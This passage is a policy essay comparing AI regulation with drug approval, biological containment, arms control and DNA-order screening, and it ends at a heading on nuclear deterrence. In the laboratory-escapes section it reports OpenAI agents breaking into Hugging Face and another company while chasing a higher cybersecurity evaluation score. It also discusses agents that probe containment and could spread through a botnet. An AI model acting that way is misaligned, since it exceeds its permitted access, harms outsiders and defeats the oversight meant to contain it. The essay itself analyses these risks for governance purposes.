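In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency would sort algorithms by how complex and dangerous they are, and require approval before sale only for the most hazardous. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examined how the FDA's methods could apply to large general-purpose models. It recommended checks throughout a model's life, with direct access for regulators and mandatory fees from developers to pay for oversight.

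Wasil and colleagues (2024), whose work Hatz reviewed, similarly call for "affirmative safety", a principle from nuclear regulation that would require developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below a preset level. The idea has had some public support, with 52% favouring pre-approval of certain AI systems in a January 2022 poll cited in AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*.

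The usual objection to requiring approval for drugs is that it delays them. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. Defenders of the law reply that the decline had started earlier. Delaying a good drug causes deaths, and the victims are hard to identify because they die of a disease that the unavailable drug might have treated.

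How strong this objection is for AI depends on how much of the drug system a proposal copies. Clinical trials take years, and a model would be obsolete before they finished, but recent American proposals involve reviews of about 30 days. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July 2026. It would test models for up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of entering the American market. A month is a modest delay and long enough to test for dangerous abilities, but it is too short to reveal a harm like that of Vioxx, which took 18 months to appear.

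Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, is harder to avoid. AI companies would fund Hassabis's proposed body, though independent experts would hold a majority on its board. The FDA has relied on industry fees for much of its drug review since 1992, so this funding alone does not disqualify the plan. The shortage of independent expertise is a larger problem. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and that companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. A regulator without the staff and computing power to run its own tests would have to accept the developers' results.

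Events in the United States have raised another objection, that a government could use its power over AI arbitrarily. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models. The order describes the testing as voluntary and rules out licensing. Later that month, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not enforce this, so it shut the models down for everyone. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, access stopped on June 12 and resumed on July 1.

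The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result a licensing system in disguise, with no published standard for what makes a model safe. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House adviser who takes the risks seriously, agrees that nobody knows the requirements. Cato dislikes FDA-style approval but considers it better in some respects, because regulators following a formal process would have to give public reasons and allow appeals. This episode is therefore stronger evidence against letting officials decide without rules than against approval itself, which Congress could limit by law.

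### The law so far

No major AI law yet requires general-purpose models to be approved before release, as medicines are. The EU AI Act comes closest for particular high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Its rules for these uses, which are not yet in force, will require providers to assess their systems against set requirements before sale, in many cases without an outside assessor. The Act already requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These developers don't need permission to release a model, but the European Commission can restrict or recall it afterwards.

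American states have mostly required disclosure. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring audits from 2028. An audit can reveal whether a company follows its own procedures, which is useful if there is no other way to check its claims. Unlike approval, an audit does not require the company to wait for a regulator to accept the evidence before selling its product.

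Proposals in Congress would give the federal government more power. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar the release of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer took part in a federal testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. It covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

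According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the November bill generally requires developers to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but lets them proceed if the government misses its deadline. American drug law had the same default before 1962. This default protects companies from an agency that stalls, but it makes public safety depend on having enough capable reviewers to finish in time.

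Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test of an unreleased model. But the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

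Anthropic's position shows how much the burden of proof matters. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reports that Amodei's June essay called for mandatory testing and said the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail. A draft bill that the company circulated in October would allow a halt only for an imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that officials would have to persuade a federal judge. The draft would therefore require the government to show that a model is too dangerous, instead of requiring the developer to show that it is safe enough, as a drug company must before selling a product.

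The draft would also override some state rules on outside audits. So would the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, as introduced in July. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, but she had not published the text by late that month. Democrats, who have largely resisted overriding state protections, won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Their victory improves the chances that the Illinois audits will take place.

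## Can AI research be contained as hazardous biology is?

Drug approval deals with products that a company wants to sell, but some biological experiments are themselves dangerous. Biologists therefore also have rules that specify the precautions each experiment needs. On a few occasions, scientists or their funders have stopped a line of work altogether.

### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

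In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. They usually put this recombinant DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria infected people.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside a cell. The letter did not ask for a pause in most other biology, and as far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

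The signatories also asked for an international meeting, which took place at the Asilomar Conference Center in California on February 24–27, 1975 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). About 150 scientists came, plus a few lawyers and journalists (Greenfieldboyce 2025, *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits*). The participants agreed to replace the pause with containment matched to each experiment's estimated risk.

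*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended combining physical containment, such as cabinets, controlled airflow and restricted access, with biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would probably do little harm. Riskier experiments needed more of both, and a few, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, remained off limits.

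The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. A laboratory that broke them could lose its grant. The guidelines did not bind private companies, though many promised to follow them.

The NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. It had evidence for doing so, since nobody had fallen ill from a recombinant organism and government scientists had tested one of the original fears in a maximum-security laboratory. They put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus.

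### Self-restraint or a narrow exercise?

Admirers of Asilomar cite the benefits of the genetic engineering that followed it. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, a report on the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, Cobb (2025) writes that anyone who uses insulin should be grateful for genetic engineering and for Asilomar, because engineered microbes now make the drug.

The good outcome is weaker evidence than it seems, because the feared hazards turned out to be small and careless researchers might have done just as well. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later regretted signing it for this reason. But the scientists did not know in 1974 that the hazards were small, and they stopped before anyone had been hurt, which is rare.

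Critics object to what the organisers left out. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), wrote that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends" and excluded the genetic alteration of people and possible abuses of the research. The organisers also set biological weapons aside. An international treaty banning them came into force a month after the conference, but the Soviet Union was already secretly expanding its biological weapons programme and later used genetic engineering in it. A voluntary agreement among scientists who published their work did not constrain that programme.

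The conference also left the decisions to the people who wanted to do the research. The lawyer Alexander Capron, who attended, recalls in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that danger was the reason for the meeting, but the scientists were mainly excited about the experiments ahead. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees Asilomar's legacy as this model of self-regulation rather than its rules. In a passage that the Center for Genetics and Society republished, he says the model may protect scientists' autonomy for a time but has ultimately bred "reactive distrust".

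The two readings are compatible. The scientists reached agreement in four days partly because they limited their discussion to accidents, and harder subjects would probably have divided them. The organisers of the 2025 meeting included some of those subjects, such as biological weapons and AI, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*. An agreement on safe AI testing might be just as achievable, but it would not settle whether anyone should build superintelligence or who should decide.

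### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

American laboratories use four biosafety levels, which two government health agencies set out in a joint manual in 1984. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that the company described as "modeled loosely" on the biological ones.

| Level | Typical organism | Main laboratory precautions | AI Safety Level, as first defined in 2023 |
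|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Hand-washing; work on an open bench | No meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access; cabinets for work that creates splashes or droplets | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be of much use |
| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | Double doors; air that flows inward | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or some ability to act autonomously |
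| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or suits with their own air supply; a shower on leaving | Not yet defined |

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models' abilities outstripped its capacity to follow the safety procedures for their level.

The borrowed scheme had a weakness from the start, because biologists assign a level to an organism they have already studied, usually after it has made people ill, and they choose from existing precautions. Anthropic was trying to write rules for future models, using safeguards that had not yet been invented. A new virus poses a similar problem, but a laboratory can handle it at level 4 until more is known, whereas AI developers have no proven top level to use in the meantime.

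### What Anthropic's 2026 rewrite kept and dropped

Anthropic (2026) explains why the company rewrote the policy in February and counts level 3 as a success. The company switched on the level 3 safeguards in May 2025, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and found their cost reasonable.

But measuring whether a model had crossed a threshold proved much harder than expected. Models passed most of the quick tests for biological risk, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the danger was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available before such trials finish. A company acting alone might also be unable to provide the safeguards planned for higher levels. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged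 that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps the level 3 protections and uses the ASL labels for safeguards already in place. It drops fixed lists of safeguards for future levels and instead calls for a strong argument that the risk is contained. It also adds a safety report every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some cases.

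It also drops the unconditional pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead, but only for as long as the lead lasts. It also promises a delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match.

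Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless competitor, when the pressure to skimp on safety is greatest. An April revision clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026), but did not commit the company to pausing.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace. This is plausible, but it also suits a company that wants to keep going. The biologists had less reason to worry about less careful rivals, because from 1976 the NIH imposed the same conditions on every laboratory it funded.

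### Later pauses in biology

In 2011 two research teams reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, whose response to flu resembles that of humans. In January 2012, thirty-nine flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such work, but the halt lasted about a year.

The US government imposed a longer pause in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Francis Collins, then the director of the NIH, said the pause halted 21 projects, 10 of which his agency later exempted. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. A funder could therefore enforce a pause for three years even though many of the researchers objected, but the order covered only federal money,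 so researchers with private or foreign funding could carry on.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things come in a left-handed or right-handed form, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so it could spread widely and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells, recommended that nobody build one without compelling evidence that it would be safe.

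The recommendation not to build mirror bacteria required little sacrifice, because such a bacterium was probably at least a decade away and no industry depended on it. It also left room for useful work, since drug makers can produce individual mirror molecules without building a living cell. Stopping short of superintelligence would require giving up more, because the research that might lead to it also produces the models companies sell today.

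### Laboratory escapes

Containment has a mixed record even when the rules are strict. Stuart Blacksell and colleagues (2023) searched published reports from 2000 to 2021 and found 309 people with laboratory-acquired infections, eight of whom died, and 16 accidental escapes of a pathogen. The true totals are probably higher, because laboratories do not publish every accident. Nobody knows how much work laboratories did in that time, so the figures do not give an accident rate.

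Some escapes have killed people who had nothing to do with the research. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, died of the disease about a year after the last natural case. At least 66 people died in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 after a military plant released anthrax, reportedly because workers had not replaced a filter. In 2004 infections at a Beijing laboratory led to nine cases of SARS and one death.

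The largest outbreaks suspected of starting in research have uncertain origins. The flu strain that spread around the world in 1977 was nearly identical to strains from about 1950, which suggests that it came from a laboratory freezer or a vaccine trial. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also broke into at least one other company while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident resembles a laboratory leak because something dangerous escaped during research at an organisation that knew it was handling a hazard, and it affected outsiders who had not agreed to the risk.

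The cause was different because a pathogen escapes passively, through a cracked pipe, a missing filter or an infected worker. Engineers can list such routes and test each one. Evolution may make a virus spread better once it is outside, but the virus cannot plan an escape. An AI agent that is good at hacking, by contrast, can probe a barrier, learn from a failed attempt and try something else. An enclosure that held last year's model may therefore not hold the next one, even if nothing in it has broken.

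Biological containment is also hard to copy. Researchers can cripple a bacterium and still learn what they want about a gene, but an evaluator measuring how well a model can hack has to let it hack. The flu experiments that the US government paused in 2014 had a similar difficulty, because studying how a virus might become more contagious required making a more contagious one.

After an escape, AI developers have some advantages over a biology laboratory. They can read records of what their agents did, and they can shut down the computers the agents run on. Shutting them down only works while the agents depend on those computers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's machinery through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Such an outbreak would be more like an epidemic, since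 nobody could end it from one place.

### The calls for restraint in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, is the nearest AI equivalent of the 1974 letter. Its signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They warn that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down deliberately, which the world now lacks, but they do not ask anyone to stop an experiment.

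Amodei's September essay went further and said that developers must improve their models more slowly. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and speed, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to letting in the evaluators. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

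Amodei also addressed what to do with the time a pause provides. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them, whereas today's models are capable enough. The biologists of 1974 also had a definite task, to estimate the hazards and agree on precautions, which made it easier to say when their pause should end.

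On September 29, six companies signed an accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in it and asks who will audit the auditors. Her question is fair, though her firm sells AI assessments, so she has an interest in stricter standards for them.

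By early December little of this was binding. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's essay. On December 3 the White House announced dates for the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. None of these milestones limits how fast a company may develop AI.

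Anthropic has made the most concrete delay. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company postponed main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research the next one. Smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

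These measures are more limited than the 1974 pause, as Amodei intends. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are AI's benefits, the danger that authoritarian states will build it first, and his belief that companies can build it safely. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this last point without arguing for it. He adds that Anthropic, by racing to superintelligence to set an example, leads others to race too.

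### What made the biologists' pause possible

Only a few laboratories could do recombinant DNA work in 1974, and their leaders knew one another. This is still partly true of AI, because few companies can train the most advanced models. Those companies' leaders quickly endorsed Amodei's essay, which suggests that the number of developers is not the main obstacle, at least within the United States.

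The biologists also depended on one main funder, the NIH, which could attach conditions to its grants. The *Summary Statement* lists the NIH among those that helped pay for Asilomar. AI companies raise their money from investors and customers, who have no comparable duty to the public and would lose financially from a long delay.

Little money was at stake in recombinant DNA when the conference met. The *Summary Statement* said that the techniques had not yet had any practical application. Genentech, the first major company built on them, opened in 1976. The following year, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a carrier of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They later said that they had destroyed the material and started again. Restraint was evidently harder once there was a prize to win. In AI, an enormous amount of money is already at stake. UA.News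 reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, eleven days before Amodei's second essay.

The biologists could also name the experiments they were giving up and continue with others. An AI developer can't easily postpone only the dangerous abilities, because a training run improves many abilities at once. And the biologists could agree among themselves, whereas Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

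Of the missing conditions, a government could most directly supply a single body with power over every developer. Amodei's November proposals would let regulators block training as well as releases, and would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones cannot. Congress could answer much of that objection by exempting models trained with little compute. But safety advocates point out that small models can also be dangerous, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

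## Does AI spread dangerous abilities as biotechnology does?

Anyone can download small AI models, which could spread dangerous abilities. Many people think biotechnology is a closer comparison for this spread than nuclear weapons, which require rare material and a government's budget. They argue that biotechnology, like AI, is cheap to copy, grows because of civilian demand, is useful to small groups and is hard to inspect.

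In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early version of this argument about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology. He noted that governments had developed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit. He expected small groups to be able to misuse these technologies without large facilities or rare materials, because "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," but knowledge alone has not proved to be enough in biology so far.

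### How well does the comparison fit?

AI is easier to copy than biotechnology. Anyone can store a genome sequence as a file, but it can't make anyone ill until someone with the right equipment, materials and skill turns it into a living organism. A copied AI model works as soon as someone loads it onto suitable chips.

Civilian demand drives both biotechnology and AI. Patients want new drugs and farmers want better crops, so a government can't shut down biotechnology to stop a few people from misusing it. The same is true of AI, which has even more kinds of customers.

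The claim about small groups is harder to judge. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people with the nerve agent sarin in 1995, and argue that AI could help a similar group do far worse. But Aum also tried to make biological weapons and failed, despite having money, trained scientists and several years. If it failed because it lacked practical skill, the danger from AI depends partly on whether a chatbot can supply that skill.

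Horowitz and Kahn think AI is only one of several things that make such weapons easier to acquire. Having more people with physics PhDs is another, and governments don't regulate advanced degrees as they do weapons. This comparison is a useful caution against alarm, but a degree takes years and puts students in contact with teachers who might notice something wrong, whereas millions of strangers can get advice from an AI model at once.

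Afina and Lewis (2023) point out in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that software, unlike nuclear materials, leaves no measurable traces. Biology is also difficult to inspect, because vaccine makers and weapons programmes can use much of the same equipment. A large data centre is easier to find than a biology laboratory, but a finished model is harder to find than either.

Afina and Lewis suggest learning from drug regulation, gene-editing rules and the European Union's reference laboratory for genetically modified food. A company that wants to sell such food in the EU must provide a way of detecting it, and the laboratory checks that the method works. Regulators could similarly require AI developers to provide a way of recognising their models' output. This would help investigators trace misuse but would not prevent it.

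### A ban without inspectors

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their possession. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring biological weapons. It applies to any biological agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that has no peaceful justification, rather than to a list of forbidden organisms. It also bans the means of delivering these agents and toxins as weapons. A country may therefore keep anthrax bacteria to develop a vaccine, but not to use in an attack.

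Because the ban depends on purpose, it also covers engineered organisms that nobody had imagined when governments signed it in 1972. An AI treaty would benefit from the same flexibility. The drawback is that inspectors cannot observe purpose directly, the way they can count containers.

The convention has no inspectors. The governments that negotiated it doubted that anyone could verify such a ban, and the United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they had little military use. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto. From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected it, arguing that the protocol would miss cheaters while exposing biodefence work and company secrets.

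The Soviet Union violated the convention on a huge scale. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation for drugs and vaccines, which employed tens of thousands of people and secretly worked on weapons. After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts toured four of its sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the Soviets were developing weapons, but their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

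An insider did more to expose Biopreparat than the visits did, which is a good reason for any AI agreement to protect whistleblowers. The case is also a warning about AI work inside companies, where a secret military project could use the same staff and equipment as a commercial one.

### Why chemical weapons have inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspection agency in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Members declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, and inspectors visit both. By July 2023, the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. The system works less well for what countries don't declare. Syria, for example, joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons.

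Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that whether a technology gets inspectors depends on how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need close access when the uses look alike, but if the technology is also widespread, that access reveals too many unrelated secrets. They call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

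Researchers examined 24 technologies and identified five that have many uses and are hard to classify as civilian or military: modern biotechnology, cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles and space technology since 1970. The only agreement they found covering any of the five is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider flawed. Nuclear technology is also hard to classify, but it has few uses, so a country can let inspectors into its reactors without revealing much about the rest of its forces.

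Their theory does not fully explain why chemical weapons have an intrusive inspection system and biological weapons have none. They rate both technologies as having little military use and wide civilian use, with the two hard to tell apart. Chemical companies, too, worried about their trade secrets and pressed for limits on inspection. Politics probably mattered as well as the technology, since Iraq had used chemical weapons on a large scale in the 1980s, shortly before governments concluded the chemical treaty.

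Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". AI looks harder to control than chemistry, because armed forces as well as companies will use it widely. But a technology's position can change. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos and the space rockets had become larger, so each side could tell them apart from above, and agreements followed. Governments might likewise make AI easier to inspect by keeping military systems in separate data centres, though they would have to trust that no military work was done in the civilian ones.

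For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe, like Klyman and Piliero, recommend limiting what states do rather than what they possess. A software treaty could ban attacks on hospitals or power grids, for example, without requiring anyone to give others access to a model. However, other states could then respond only after the damage is done, which may be acceptable for a brief power cut but not for a pandemic.

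A ban that nobody can verify still has some value. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* points out that hardly any state now claims to possess biological weapons, and that scientists could not admit to working on them. AI is unlikely to acquire the same stigma. Many of the governments that gave up biological weapons thought they could do without them, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that armed forces want the abilities an AI moratorium would forbid.

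### Screening DNA orders

Some of the most practical controls in biology apply to purchases. Researchers routinely order DNA from companies that make it to a requested sequence. Before filling an order, a company that screens compares the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If something looks wrong, its staff ask about the intended use and can refuse the order. These companies are a chokepoint for control because many customers depend on a limited number of them for a physical product.

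Leading suppliers agreed on common screening rules in 2009, and the US government published voluntary guidance the next year. A 2024 federal framework would have made government-funded researchers buy only from companies that screen, but an executive order in May 2025 called for officials to revise or replace it. Voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because they bear the cost and may lose impatient customers to companies that don't check.

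Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to adopt similar measures. A model would refuse requests for help with weapons, and the company would check the identity of customers who need access to sensitive abilities. A vetted vaccine researcher could then get fuller answers than an anonymous user.

Screening is harder for an AI company than for a DNA supplier, though. The supplier can compare an order with a list of known hazards, but no list covers every question that might help an attacker. Students also ask many of the same questions. And the company can check only people who use its own service, not somebody who runs a downloaded model at home.

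That person may still need to buy DNA, so compulsory screening of DNA orders would remain useful even if every safeguard on AI models failed. Screening also would not burden ordinary AI users. The case for it is one of the strongest among the measures in this comparison.

### Can a chatbot teach laboratory skills?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on whether AI gives novices practical skill. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters switched off. Participants had eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt, without expert help, tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus.

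Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, and generally got further through each task. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI modestly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

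The trial was too small to show whether AI helped, because so few people finished. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is good evidence that those models did not have a very large effect, but weak evidence that they had no effect.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often cannot recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question.

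Developers have been more cautious about their models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both turned on stronger biological safeguards for new models without having shown that the models had crossed the relevant danger thresholds. In February 2026, the same month as the trial, Anthropic admitted that it could no longer use its quick tests to show that the risk was low.

Both positions can be right. The developers were judging newer models, largely by written tests, and good written answers do not guarantee good work in the lab. The trial estimated the average effect on novices, while developers deciding on safeguards have to ask whether they can rule out serious help to anyone, including a skilled attacker. When a mistake could start a pandemic, failing to find an effect in 153 people is not enough reason to drop the safeguards.

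Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Newer tools make fewer errors, and people are learning to use them better. On the other hand, the trial provided a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer cannot recall weights that it has published. Withdrawing the official download would stop only people who had not yet found another source.

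How much this matters depends partly on how far open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, trail the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the gap averaged about three months. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models, which include many of the leading open ones, had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023. Both figures describe general ability and may not hold for biology, where a developer can leave hazardous material out of the training data. Still, they suggest that safeguards on closed models delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only months.

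Biological copying is different because it can happen without human help. Joy observed that a bomb explodes once, while something that replicates can become many. If each infected person infects two others, about a million people are infected in the twentieth round. The outbreak shrinks only when each case leads to fewer than one new case on average.

A model's weights do not spread by themselves as organisms can, since someone has to copy the file and supply the chips to run it. But some software does spread by itself, such as computer worms. Bill Joy wrote in 2000 that self-copying software could at worst disable a machine or a network. That now seems to understate the harm, because hospitals and power companies depend on networks.

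Amodei fears that an AI agent could spread through hijacked computers. A virus uses the cells of its host, but a large model needs powerful chips that most computers lack, which would limit the agent's spread. That limit will weaken if developers fit dangerous abilities into smaller models.

### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Spreading an ability widely is less worrying if it helps defenders at least as much as attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure. A new pathogen can spread faster than researchers can develop a cure. Operators of power and water systems may leave known software flaws unfixed for years because they cannot interrupt service or the software's maker has gone out of business.

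The COVID-19 pandemic supports their view of biology. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators authorised the first vaccines only that December. Most of that time went on trials and manufacturing, which AI can shorten much less than design. But some defences don't depend on knowing the pathogen. Better ventilation and masks work against many airborne diseases, and governments can install or stockpile them before an outbreak.

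The novice trial is also somewhat encouraging for defenders. Hong and colleagues note that trained researchers have worked successfully with AI, probably because they can spot its errors. If AI helps experts more than beginners, it currently helps the many scientists who work on medicines more than it helps an amateur attacker. But it could also help a state weapons programme, which would have experts too.

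Software companies can produce a patch much faster than drug companies can produce a vaccine, but customers have to install it. Microsoft patched the flaw behind WannaCry about two months before the attack in May 2017, but the worm still disrupted about a third of England's NHS hospital trusts. AI can help companies find flaws and write patches sooner, but it does less for a hospital that cannot take its old machines out of service.

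Giving defenders a new model first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5, makes the most sense where they can act within the few months before open models catch up. A few months is long enough to update a web browser on most people's computers, but too short to replace the control software of a power grid, or to test a vaccine and manufacture it for a whole population.

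## How did mutual assured destruction work, and how safe was it?

During the Cold War, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could protect its cities from a full nuclear attack, and giving defenders a head start would not have changed that. Each relied on threatening to destroy the other in return. Many people credit this threat with preventing a third world war.

### Punishment and denial

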